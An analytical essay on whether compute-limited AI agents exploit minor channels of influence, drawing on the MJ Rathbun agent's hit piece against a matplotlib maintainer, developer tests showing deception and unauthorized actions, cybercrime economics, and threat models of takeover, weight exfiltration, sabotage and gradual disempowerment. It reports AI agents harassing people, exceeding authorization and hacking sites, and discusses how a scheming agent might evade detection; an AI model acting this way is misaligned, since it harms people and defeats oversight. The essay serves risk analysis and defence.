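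Kowalkiewicz's bot used $20 of computation in a few hours. For an agent that earns its own tokens, that would be the earnings from one fact-checking job. Such an agent would have had a good reason to choose paid work over Moltbook, but Moltbook's agents were spending their owners' money. Kowalkiewicz was more impressed that agents could find a website, open an account and start interacting without help. This ability makes every similar channel easier to start using, which could matter later to an agent with something to gain from posting.

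### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a post targeting Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program that people download about 130 million times a month. As far as anyone has established, no person had asked for the post. The agent used the account name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work continuously on someone's computer and act online. It had submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster, and Shambaugh had closed the request because matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved.

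The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI, insecurity and protecting his territory. It had looked through his past contributions and searched for personal information about him. Some of the post's details were invented. According to Willison, the agent then linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code, where the other maintainers would see it. A second post described the dispute as a war against gatekeeping. The agent later apologized in the discussion and on its blog, and kept submitting code to other projects. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the attack "ineffectual" but thinks a similar one could work today against a more vulnerable person.

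Shambaugh obtained the account's activity record and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. In a follow-up on his website, The Shamblog, he takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but leaves open whether its operator had told it to retaliate against people who got in its way. The long unbroken run shows that software was doing the work, but a person could still have directed the attack with an instruction that took a few seconds to type.

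The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. In Shambaugh's account of their exchange, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and otherwise gave it very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond on its own without asking. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why. Nobody has independently confirmed the operator's story, and the operator had reason to play down their own role.

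The operator had told the agent to set up a website, blog often about its work and record its dealings with other developers, so the agent didn't discover on its own that blogging was a way to influence people. A rejected code change was an obvious subject for the blog it already had, but the agent turned a progress report into an attack on its own initiative. The case fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent with a small budget uses a minor channel only after somebody else has paid for the set-up. At Fable 5.2's price, writing 1,100 words costs about 6 cents.

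The attack could have been a step towards the assigned task. The agent's job was to get code accepted, a maintainer had rejected its change, and public criticism might have changed his mind or his colleagues'. Simon's theory predicts a wider search after a setback like this. But the rejected change was minor, the agent had thousands of other projects to work on, and a public fight risked turning their maintainers against it too. An agent that weighed the risk of exposure would have moved on to another bug.

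Imitation explains some of this better. Many posts online denounce a named person in much the same style, and one reader of Shambaugh's blog recognized the attack as a standard example. The operator also quoted lines from the file that defined the agent's personality, including an instruction not to stand down, and couldn't say which model had added or changed some of them. A model playing a stubborn campaigner who has just suffered an injustice will tend to write what such a person would write. Both explanations can be true, since an agent may choose a step towards its task by copying what people do in the same position.

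The evidence is weaker that the attack served some further goal of the agent's own. In its profile, the agent described its mission as to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", which might suggest an interest in its own survival. But it apologized and went back to fixing bugs while the dispute was still attracting attention, which an agent with a lasting aim of that kind is very unlikely to have done.

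In a later comment, the agent wrote that it had since received guidance to work out problems with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing". Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it. If the guidance was real, someone had to tell the agent that arguing used up its budget, which the kind of bounded agent the theory describes would have taken into account before it started.

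### Stray actions in developers' tests

Developers also test models for unassigned actions before release, and in these tests they know what the instructions were. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

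An agent can exceed its authorization by deleting files or changing settings as easily as by posting, so this isn't specific evidence about minor channels of influence. It suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model better at keeping to its task. It also means that the agents people can buy have been filtered. If companies hold back the models that stray most, the public will see fewer unassigned actions than those models would have produced. Open models have no such filter once an operator removes their safeguards.

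The most useful figure would be the share of runs in which an agent with a goal and access to a social network posts without being told to. Even a careful test can miss behaviour that matters at scale. If a developer watches 300 runs and sees no such posts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Across a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 10,000 such posts. Ruling out more than ten a day would take about 300,000 runs without one.

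The setting also has to be realistic. A test that gives an agent an embarrassing document and access to an email account makes one channel unusually obvious and valuable, and the model may also realize it is being tested. Such a test shows what the agent does with a large opportunity placed in front of it, but not whether it would look for a small one.

### Why incidents don't give a frequency

The attack on Shambaugh became news because it was strange. Journalists don't report on agents that do nothing after their code is rejected. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how many agents are running, how often they do something of this kind, and how likely such an act is to become public. An incident establishes that the behaviour is possible, but it doesn't help us tell whether such acts are uncommon or just seldom become public.

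Shambaugh wrote that people had installed the software behind these agents on hundreds of thousands of computers. Suppose 200,000 agents were running and one public attack on a developer was reported. If every attack became news, one agent in 200,000 made such an attack. If only one attack in a thousand became news, there were about a thousand attacks, or one for every 200 agents. The single report is consistent with both rates, but the first would barely concern a security planner and the second would be alarming.

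Whether an incident becomes public also depends on the victim. Shambaugh had experimented with agents, knew that one was behind the account, and could spend hours on a reply that same day. Someone else might have assumed that an angry person was responsible and said nothing. Similarly, iLands became well known partly because its agents wrote to technology journalists.

Selection also affects how competent the agents appear. Meta finds covert networks by how their accounts behave and connect with each other, so clumsy networks are easier to find. The campaigns that officials called crude are ones that were caught, and their crudeness doesn't establish whether better ones have gone undetected.

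Press reports are a particularly poor guide to how often agents use minor channels, and could make this use look either more or less common than it is. Agents that post nothing go unreported, which makes agents look more active than they are. But most uses of a minor channel would leave little trace. When an agent adds a polite, slightly useful comment to a forum thread, nobody notices it or has a reason to complain, so it goes unreported too.

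Public records could provide a better estimate. Shambaugh showed that anyone can download an account's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib and many other projects develop their code. A researcher could collect several thousand code changes that maintainers had rejected from accounts known to be agents, then count how many agents responded with a public post, emailed another maintainer or did nothing. Comparing this with what agents did after their changes were accepted would show whether a setback makes them turn to other channels. Separating the agents that had instructions to blog from those that didn't would show how much their response depends on someone having already set up a channel.

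## How human attackers with limited effort choose among many openings

We can't learn from a few incidents how often AI agents use minor channels, because nobody records the channels they pass up. Records of computer crime are better because researchers list software flaws whether or not anyone attacks them, and surveys count people with weak passwords as well as people whose accounts criminals take over. Like AI agents with limited compute, criminals have far more openings than they have time to use, so decades of these records give some idea of which openings a limited attacker leaves alone.

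### Why most weak targets go untouched

If criminals used every opening, they would have far more victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and 90% shared passwords across accounts. Yet estimates from the time suggest that criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

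Security experts often assume that a person is only as safe as their weakest defence. That makes sense if one determined attacker is after one person, but there were two billion internet users and nowhere near two billion attackers. Florêncio and Herley instead model an attacker who tries one method on *N* people and expects a profit of

(1 − *s*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *C*(*N*)

Here *s* is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person *i*, *G*ᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking everyone. The attacker can't tell in advance who is vulnerable, so the gains from a few people have to cover the effort wasted on the others.

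Suppose a bank account holds $100 and its owner's password is their dog's name. Florêncio and Herley assume that 1% of people choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. Only one person in a million meets all three conditions. If 100 attackers try the same method, they all get into the same account, and each gains an average of $1 after searching for a million dogs' names.

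The owner of that account is safe because few other people have made the same mistake. Attackers don't use a method that works on too few people to be profitable, so even the people it would work on are safe from it. Florêncio and Herley say that everyone can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways.

Attackers may also ignore a working method because they have a better one, as the shadow-price rule implies. Researchers found a way to make a shop's payment terminal accept a European bank card without the correct PIN. But European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't have that protection, so criminals had little reason to use the method.

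Criminals neglect fewer openings than the low rate of harm suggests, because some attacks get past the victim and then fail. Stolen bank passwords reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, which suggests that thieves had plenty of passwords but struggled to turn them into cash. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. A thief who is short of mules gains almost nothing from stealing more passwords, however easy that is.

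### Avoiding poor prospects

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out whom an attacker should pursue when every attempt takes effort. A person is viable if attacking them brings a net gain of *G*, while an attempt on anyone else loses *C*. If *d* is the share of people who are viable, attacking everyone is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 is viable, a success has to bring more than 99 times what a failure costs.

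An attacker who can recognize promising targets does better by attacking only those. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when comparing the two. The most profitable strategy depends heavily on how many people are viable:

| Viable people per 1,000 | People attacked | Viable people attacked |
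|---|---|---|
| 100 | 246 | 82 |
| 10 | 16 | 3.4 |

When the number of viable people falls by a factor of 10, the number of successful attacks falls by a factor of 24. After that drop, the attacker leaves about two thirds of the remaining viable people alone, because reaching them would mean wasting too much effort on people who aren't viable.

Many small openings are therefore worth less than one large one. Herley divides the viable people in the second case into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack. The attacker then reaches 2% of them instead of 34%. An agent would face the same problem with 20 small forums if it had to work out separately who in each was worth approaching. The problem would shrink if what it learned in one forum also applied to the others.

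This reasoning also explains the implausible emails that Herley's title refers to, which offer strangers a share of a fortune. On a website that collects them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and 34% mentioned another West African country, although many people associate such stories with fraud. Sending the emails takes almost no effort, but the scammer has to correspond with everyone who replies. An absurd story saves effort by putting off people who would have become suspicious later.

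In an invented example, corresponding with each person who replies costs a scammer $20 in effort, and each victim pays $1,000. A believable email draws 1,000 replies and ten victims, so the scammer spends $20,000 to collect $10,000. An absurd email draws 50 replies and five victims, so the scammer spends $1,000 to collect $5,000 and is better off despite having half as many victims. Herley didn't compare the profits from different emails, so scammers may just be copying each other, but his explanation fits the emails they write.

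A small budget makes an attacker even more selective. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success, however large the prize. That attacker can't tell whether the method is bad or they were just unlucky. Herley therefore expects attackers with small budgets to pass up attacks that rarely succeed, even if they would be profitable on average.

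### What attackers did with 100,000 flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published between 1 January and 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws, and says the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

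If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, they still exploit more as the total grows. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. The number they ignored would also double, from 49,300 to 98,600.

Over a longer period, the share has fallen, from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. Attackers may still catch up, since exploitation often starts months or years after publication.

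VulnCheck's percentage compares two counts from the same period, but a flaw that attackers first exploit this year may be several years old. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that only 422 of them were new that year, about 1% of the flaws published in 2025.

The website Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, because the number of published flaws has grown partly as more organizations have gained the right to register them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of those organizations have been clearing backlogs. Part of the fall in the exploited share may therefore come from changes in record-keeping rather than in attackers' choices.

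Even a perfectly measured share would be only modest evidence that attackers skip flaws because their effort is limited. Some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, as Wilson (2026) notes in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, and even an exhaustive optimizer would skip a flaw that gained it nothing. A second way into the same program adds little once the first one works, just as a second account adds little if it has the same followers as the first.

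A case from November 2026 shows attackers choosing among flaws in a single program. Researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that doctors use to keep medical records. VulnCheck set up decoy servers running the software, and the first attacks came within a day. Over the next 23 days, the servers recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, aimed at only eight flaws, two of which were older (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). The attackers repeated a few methods instead of working through the list. Attackers elsewhere may have used other flaws that these decoys didn't record.

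### What cheaper effort changes

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC said attackers were becoming faster and more persistent, and were working at larger scale and lower cost. They combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with other models accessed through illegal resellers. However, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

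This is compatible with a flat or falling exploited share. When attacks take less effort, attackers may exploit more flaws or use the same flaws against more victims, and the exploited share measures only the first. Similarly, an agent whose tokens became cheaper might email more people before trying a social network.

Google's figures suggest that attackers are also exploiting more flaws, but selectively. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, and think AI may be helping them do this by analysing the fixes that software companies publish.

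Under Herley's formula, a scammer can profitably pursue more targets when each attempt costs less. Suppose a success brings in a net $1,000 and a failed correspondence costs $20. Writing back to everyone who replies is then worthwhile only if more than about one in 50 will pay. If an AI agent handles the correspondence and a failure costs 20 cents, one in 5,000 is enough. The scammer can also send more believable emails, because little effort is wasted on people who reply and then back out.

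But low prices don't make every small opening profitable. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, reading 20,000 tokens about each of a million people and writing a short verdict on each costs about $2,250. In the dog's name example, that search would get into a single $100 account. If the AI could find the dog's name for 10% of people instead of 1%, and the same for the bank username, it would get into 100 accounts worth $10,000 in total, so skill at finding information matters as much here as price. A lone attacker would then make a profit, but 100 rivals would collect an average of $100 each and lose money.

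Some of an attacker's costs, such as recruiting money mules, don't fall with the price of tokens. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. As AI makes the rest of an attack cheaper, the remaining human work increasingly determines which openings criminals use.

### Where AI agents differ from criminals

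Florêncio and Herley's model covers only attackers who want money, leaving out spies and people with a grudge. An agent that wants directors to adopt a proposal doesn't need to turn its success into money. If a post changes a director's mind, the agent already has what it wanted, so it may find a use for openings that criminals ignore because they can't make money from them.

Criminals who want money can also take it from anyone, whereas the agent needs the votes of particular people. In Florêncio and Herley's model, an attacker who is after one person picks the method with the best chance of success for the effort it takes, which may be a method no mass attacker would use. A model railway forum is a poor place to sway the public, but it could be the best way to reach a director who reads it every evening. The agent would still choose its best opening for each director, so this isn't a reason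 to expect it to try every opening.

Criminals also risk arrest. Florêncio and Herley treat that risk as negligible and explain restraint by the cost of attacking, while in some other models of computer crime the main limit is the risk of being caught. If fear of prison accounts for much of the restraint, the records are weaker evidence about scarce effort than they seem. An AI agent can't go to prison, though it may lose its accounts or be shut down, and we can't infer from criminals' behaviour how strongly that would deter it.

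Criminals also can't copy themselves. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates that even with two million attackers, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one. Someone with enough computing power can start more agents far faster than a gang can recruit and train people, and copies that share a goal can divide up the targets instead of competing for them. In the improved search for dogs' names, 100 criminals would each pay $2,250 to collect $100, while 100 cooperating copies would pay for the search once and collect all $10,000.

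## What this means for threat models that assume an AI tries everything

Computer criminals leave most weak targets alone, and language models often stop with much of their budget unspent. Findings like these are evidence against using threat models in which an AI tries every opening to forecast what it will do. But planners also use that assumption as a standard for designing defences, and it can be sound for that purpose even if an AI wouldn't try everything.

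### Forecasts and design standards

A security team might assume that an agent will try every social network, mailing list and comment section it can reach. That prediction is wrong if the agent only writes its report. The team can still require its defences to withstand an agent that tries everything, because that requirement isn't a prediction about what the agent will do. The team can also ask whether meeting the requirement is worth the effort.

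People often state a design standard as if it were a forecast. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety to computer security, where defenders face intelligent adversaries who will "seek out any flaw in our defense". Most attackers don't look for every flaw, but a programmer who works as if they did will write safer software.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, treats assessing threats and setting a "design basis threat" as separate steps. Operators then design their security to withstand that threat. In *Threat Assessment*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its own version for sabotage a "reasonable hypothetical threat". It isn't a prediction that anyone will attack a particular plant or a list of everything an attacker could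 do.

Evidence that agents neglect a channel matters less to a design standard when the possible damage is greater. Suppose closing a channel costs $1 million. If an agent could do $2 million of damage through it, closing it is worthwhile only if the chance of use is above 50%, so a team that lowers its estimate from 90% to 1% should leave it open. If the damage would be $100 billion, the team should close the channel unless the chance of use is below one in 100,000. Showing that the chance is that low would take about 300,000 realistic test runs without a single attempt. The experiments on how agents spend budgets fall far short of that, so they give no reason to relax a standard where failure would be catastrophic.

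An agent can also seriously harm people through a channel that gives it little influence. The attack on Scott Shambaugh, for example, could have seriously harmed someone more vulnerable.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, though this is rarely true, because a method that is safe under that assumption is safe under any milder one. Evidence that eavesdroppers are rare doesn't affect this reasoning.

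Whether agents bother with minor channels affects the argument that many unlikely failures add up. The post's author thinks there are probably 100 scenarios as plausible as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 10%. If evidence lowered each chance to 0.01%, the chance of at least one would fall to about 1%.

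Another argument for assuming the worst applies when a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, is actively working against its overseers. If ten people check its plans for hidden dangers, it will probably think of one they miss. This argument rests on a forecast, but evidence that AIs neglect minor channels weakens it only slightly, because the AI can ignore most channels and still find the one good opening it needs.

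### Takeover by one decisive route

In one common threat model, an AI takes control in a single move. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* predicts that a powerful misaligned AI would probably wait until its developers deployed it to the internet, and then kill everyone. Anthropic's early 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers a less extreme case, in which the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to an outside server. According to the report, this would take few harmful actions, at least at the start, but they would be very difficult.

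Neither scenario requires minor channels, so neglecting them wouldn't make either scenario less likely, but it would make both harder to anticipate. If an agent first made 300 small moves, each with an independent 1% chance of being noticed, the chance of somebody noticing at least one would be 95%. Anthropic expects that detecting a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important work or modify it heavily. An agent with a decisive plan therefore has good reason to ignore minor channels, as Carlsmith's patient schemer does. If agents did exploit them, takeover might become slightly easier, but people would get more warning.

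An AI that tries everything is more plausible after a takeover than before one. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between harvesting the Sun's energy and harvesting the energy in living things. His test is whether living things contain more energy than the AI would use to extract it. An activity that passes this test yields more of a resource than it uses, so scarcity is no reason to skip it. A social media post seldom gains an agent as many tokens as it took to write, so this argument is a poor guide to how an agent behaves while its compute is limited.

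### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people losing control through a long series of small changes, "without any coordinated power-seeking". Companies hand decisions to AI systems because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Workers lose income and therefore influence as consumers. States funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies can use their new economic power to influence laws and public opinion.

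This threat model depends on many small influences, but it doesn't require any agent to look for minor channels. An AI that screens job applicants influences the economy a little with every decision, and it would make those decisions even if it ignored every other channel, because they are its assigned task. Evidence that agents neglect social media therefore barely weakens the argument.

Exploitation could speed the process up. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to follow existing incentives more effectively than people do, including incentives that are bad for people. A purchasing agent that also used its spare tokens to lobby for looser rules on automated purchasing would add political pressure to the existing economic pressure. But the process depends more on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted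 technological progress as a shared assumption of those scenarios. If progress stalled while people were still better at much of the work, companies would have less reason to replace them, whatever agents did with their spare tokens.

Small acts could also be intended to do harm. Anthropic considers a model that deliberately does poor work on AI safety research, for example by writing buggy code or pursuing unpromising ideas. It classes these acts as simple, but the model would have to repeat them very often to cause a catastrophe. In early 2026, Anthropic thought such sabotage was unlikely to make a particular experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, because people still took part in all the critical work.

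Limited compute gives an agent little reason not to sabotage its assigned work, because doing a task badly may use no more tokens than doing it well. An agent that ignored every social network to save compute could still do this kind of damage. The risk of exposure might restrain it, or it might have no goal of doing such damage, which is the main reason Anthropic gives for thinking the danger is small.

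### Harm by agents that people direct

In the threat model of Schroeder and colleagues, people direct swarms of AI-run accounts. This model does depend on minor channels, because each post achieves little alone. But a person decides to use those channels, so evidence that agents seldom post on their own initiative does not show that they will seldom post when told to.

In this threat model, the operator's budget is the one that matters. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models up to August, concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against a wider range of targets with fewer resources. An attacker may therefore find it worth spending a few cents of computation on an opening that wasn't worth an hour of a person's time.

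Some operators might gain from getting caught. Schroeder and colleagues point out that exposing a campaign can spread as much confusion as a successful deception. In the earlier budget example, an agent with 30 units puts everything into its main channel because the last unit there returns 2.5, while the first unit of posting returns only 2. If exposure is worth an average of 0.6 per unit of posting to the operator, that first unit returns 2.6 and the agent should start posting. Publicizing such a campaign could therefore encourage another.

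Neglect of minor channels would matter more if the operator set only the outcome and the agents chose how to pursue it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes an advanced level at which swarms change their own intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks among themselves. Such a swarm might overlook small forums that a human organizer would have thought of. But nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use, and an operator who noticed the omission could correct it with one instruction.

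### What silence shows

People who expect a misaligned agent to try everything may be reassured when an agent with access to a social network never posts. How reassured they should be depends on how likely a misaligned agent was to post. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(misaligned | no post) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)]

Here *p* is the estimated chance, before anyone looks, that the agent is misaligned, *m* is the chance that a misaligned agent would post unasked, and *h* is the chance that a harmless one would. Suppose *p* is 10% and *h* is 1%. If *m* is 0.99, the top of the fraction is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the bottom is 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.892, so the estimate falls to about 0.1%. If *m* is 0.10, the top is 0.09 and the bottom is 0.981, so the estimate falls only to about 9.2%.

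| Chance that a misaligned agent posts | Belief after no post | Belief after a post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 5.3% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 9.2% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 10.1% | 0 |

In the bottom row, a misaligned agent is so careful that it never posts, while harmless agents occasionally do, so silence is very slight evidence of misalignment. Someone who thought 0.99 and 0.10 equally plausible should end up with a probability of misalignment of about 4.9%.

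The chance that a harmless agent posts is a guess, but it probably isn't zero. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic (2026) treats the post about Shambaugh as an attempt to coerce him and a real-world warning sign, but much of the agent's behavior may come from instructions and imitation. If one harmless agent in ten wrote such a post, a post would not be evidence of misalignment in the row where *m* is 0.10.

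Whether watching for longer helps depends on whether agents decide afresh in each run. If every misaligned agent has a fresh 10% chance of posting in each run, and every harmless one a 1% chance, 20 runs without a post reduce the probability that an agent is misaligned from 10% to 1.6%. But if one misaligned agent in ten and one harmless agent in 100 post at every opportunity, and the rest never do, the probability is 9.2% after a thousand runs without a post, the same as after one. An agent that decides once to keep quiet, and stores the decision, is closer to this second case.

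Observers may also miss posts. Suppose a misaligned agent posts with probability 0.99. If observers notice only half of all posts, seeing none lowers the probability that the agent is misaligned to 5.3%, compared with 0.1% if they notice every post. If they notice a tenth, it falls only to 9.1%.

Developers already treat a lack of warning signs as evidence against misalignment. Anthropic argued in its report on Opus 4.6 that people had used its earlier models so widely that coherent misaligned goals would probably have produced such signs. It acknowledged an exception for a model that decides it can't risk getting caught and so does nothing noticeable for months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that current models would reach that point without some earlier failure revealing the danger.

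METR, which evaluates AI models, examined a nearly identical report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR had also seen mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed, and suspected there was more. It objected that Anthropic never stated how much misbehaviour it would expect from a model with dangerous goals. That figure corresponds to *m*, and without it nobody can calculate how reassuring the absence of major incidents is.

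The same difficulty affects reasoning tokens. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives as one reason that models' written reasoning in ordinary training showed no trace of scheming, even where nobody had trained that reasoning to look harmless. This is good evidence if a schemer would usually write its plans down, but weak evidence if it could scheme without doing so.

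Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's new report, finds that many of the report's arguments treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. These arguments therefore depend on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret.

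The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. These incidents weren't secret campaigns, but they suggest that the chance of noticing an unexpected action can be well below 100% even when the agent doesn't hide it.

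Silence is also evidence only about the model that people observed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a model's inputs and outputs can't distinguish a model that will stay aligned after further training from one that a single training step would make misaligned. The proof shows that such models are possible but doesn't establish that they are common. Still, a developer that updates an agent every month can't simply add up the silent months as evidence about the current version.

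### Defenders have budgets too

A defender who tries to guard every minor channel faces the same choice as the agent, because time spent on minor channels is taken from larger ones. Suppose a team has 100 hours. The main channel carries an expected loss of 1,000, which halves with every ten hours the team works on it. There are also 50 minor channels, each of which would cause a loss of 0.5 if an agent used it and would take the team two hours to close.

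| Hours on main channel | Minor channels closed | Expected loss if agents try everything | Expected loss if agents use one minor channel in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 23.9 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 43.8 | 32.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even if agents try everything, the team should close only about ten of the 50 minor channels, because closing all of them would leave the main channel unguarded. If agents use only one minor channel in ten, the team should spend all its time on the main channel. A prediction that agents will neglect minor channels is therefore useful for dividing up effort, even when it is too uncertain to justify leaving a catastrophic opening unguarded.

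Some measures cover many openings at once. A rule that an agent may not open accounts applies to every network that requires one, so the team needn't examine each network separately. Cutting the agent off from the internet covers still more, but prevents much of the work people want from an agent. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* says the solution that does best in the worst case is usually unacceptably bad. Another expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible to solve.

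Defenders can also choose a few threats to represent the rest. Anthropic analysed eight pathways to catastrophe that it considered "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance overall. METR agreed with this approach, but TheZvi disagrees because a developer prepares for the dangers on its list, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would handle one it hadn't listed.

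According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report included leaks that harm the developer, and this looked like the threat Anthropic was least able to rule out. The eight pathways listed in 2026 don't include it. Anthropic may have judged that leaks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. But a leak could take a single post, so scarce compute would be a poor reason to leave it out.

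### When a neglected channel becomes attractive

Closing the main channel can lead an agent to use minor ones. In the budget example, if a defender closes the main channel to the agent with 30 units, the agent has no better use for them and may put them all into posts.

Closing the main channel has still worked as a defence, because posting brings the agent so little that its payoff falls from 139 to 4.1. Someone who counted posts would see a sudden increase and might conclude that the closure had made matters worse. With 20 equally good minor channels whose effects add up, the agent could recover a payoff of 28, a fifth of what it had before. Displacement is therefore a bigger problem when there are many distinct minor channels than when many accounts reach the same readers.

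Cheaper compute can have a similar effect without any action by the defender. If the agent's budget grew past the 40-unit threshold, a test that found no posts at 30 units would be out of date. In nuclear security, the IAEA advises authorities to review threat assessments and design basis threats regularly and revise them as needed. AI developers may need to do so more often. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that TheZvi thinks would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

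A team can check for displacement before it happens by repeating a test with the main channel closed, and again with several times the budget. An agent that ignores the social network in every version of the test is less likely to turn to it later than one that ignores it only while its report is going well.
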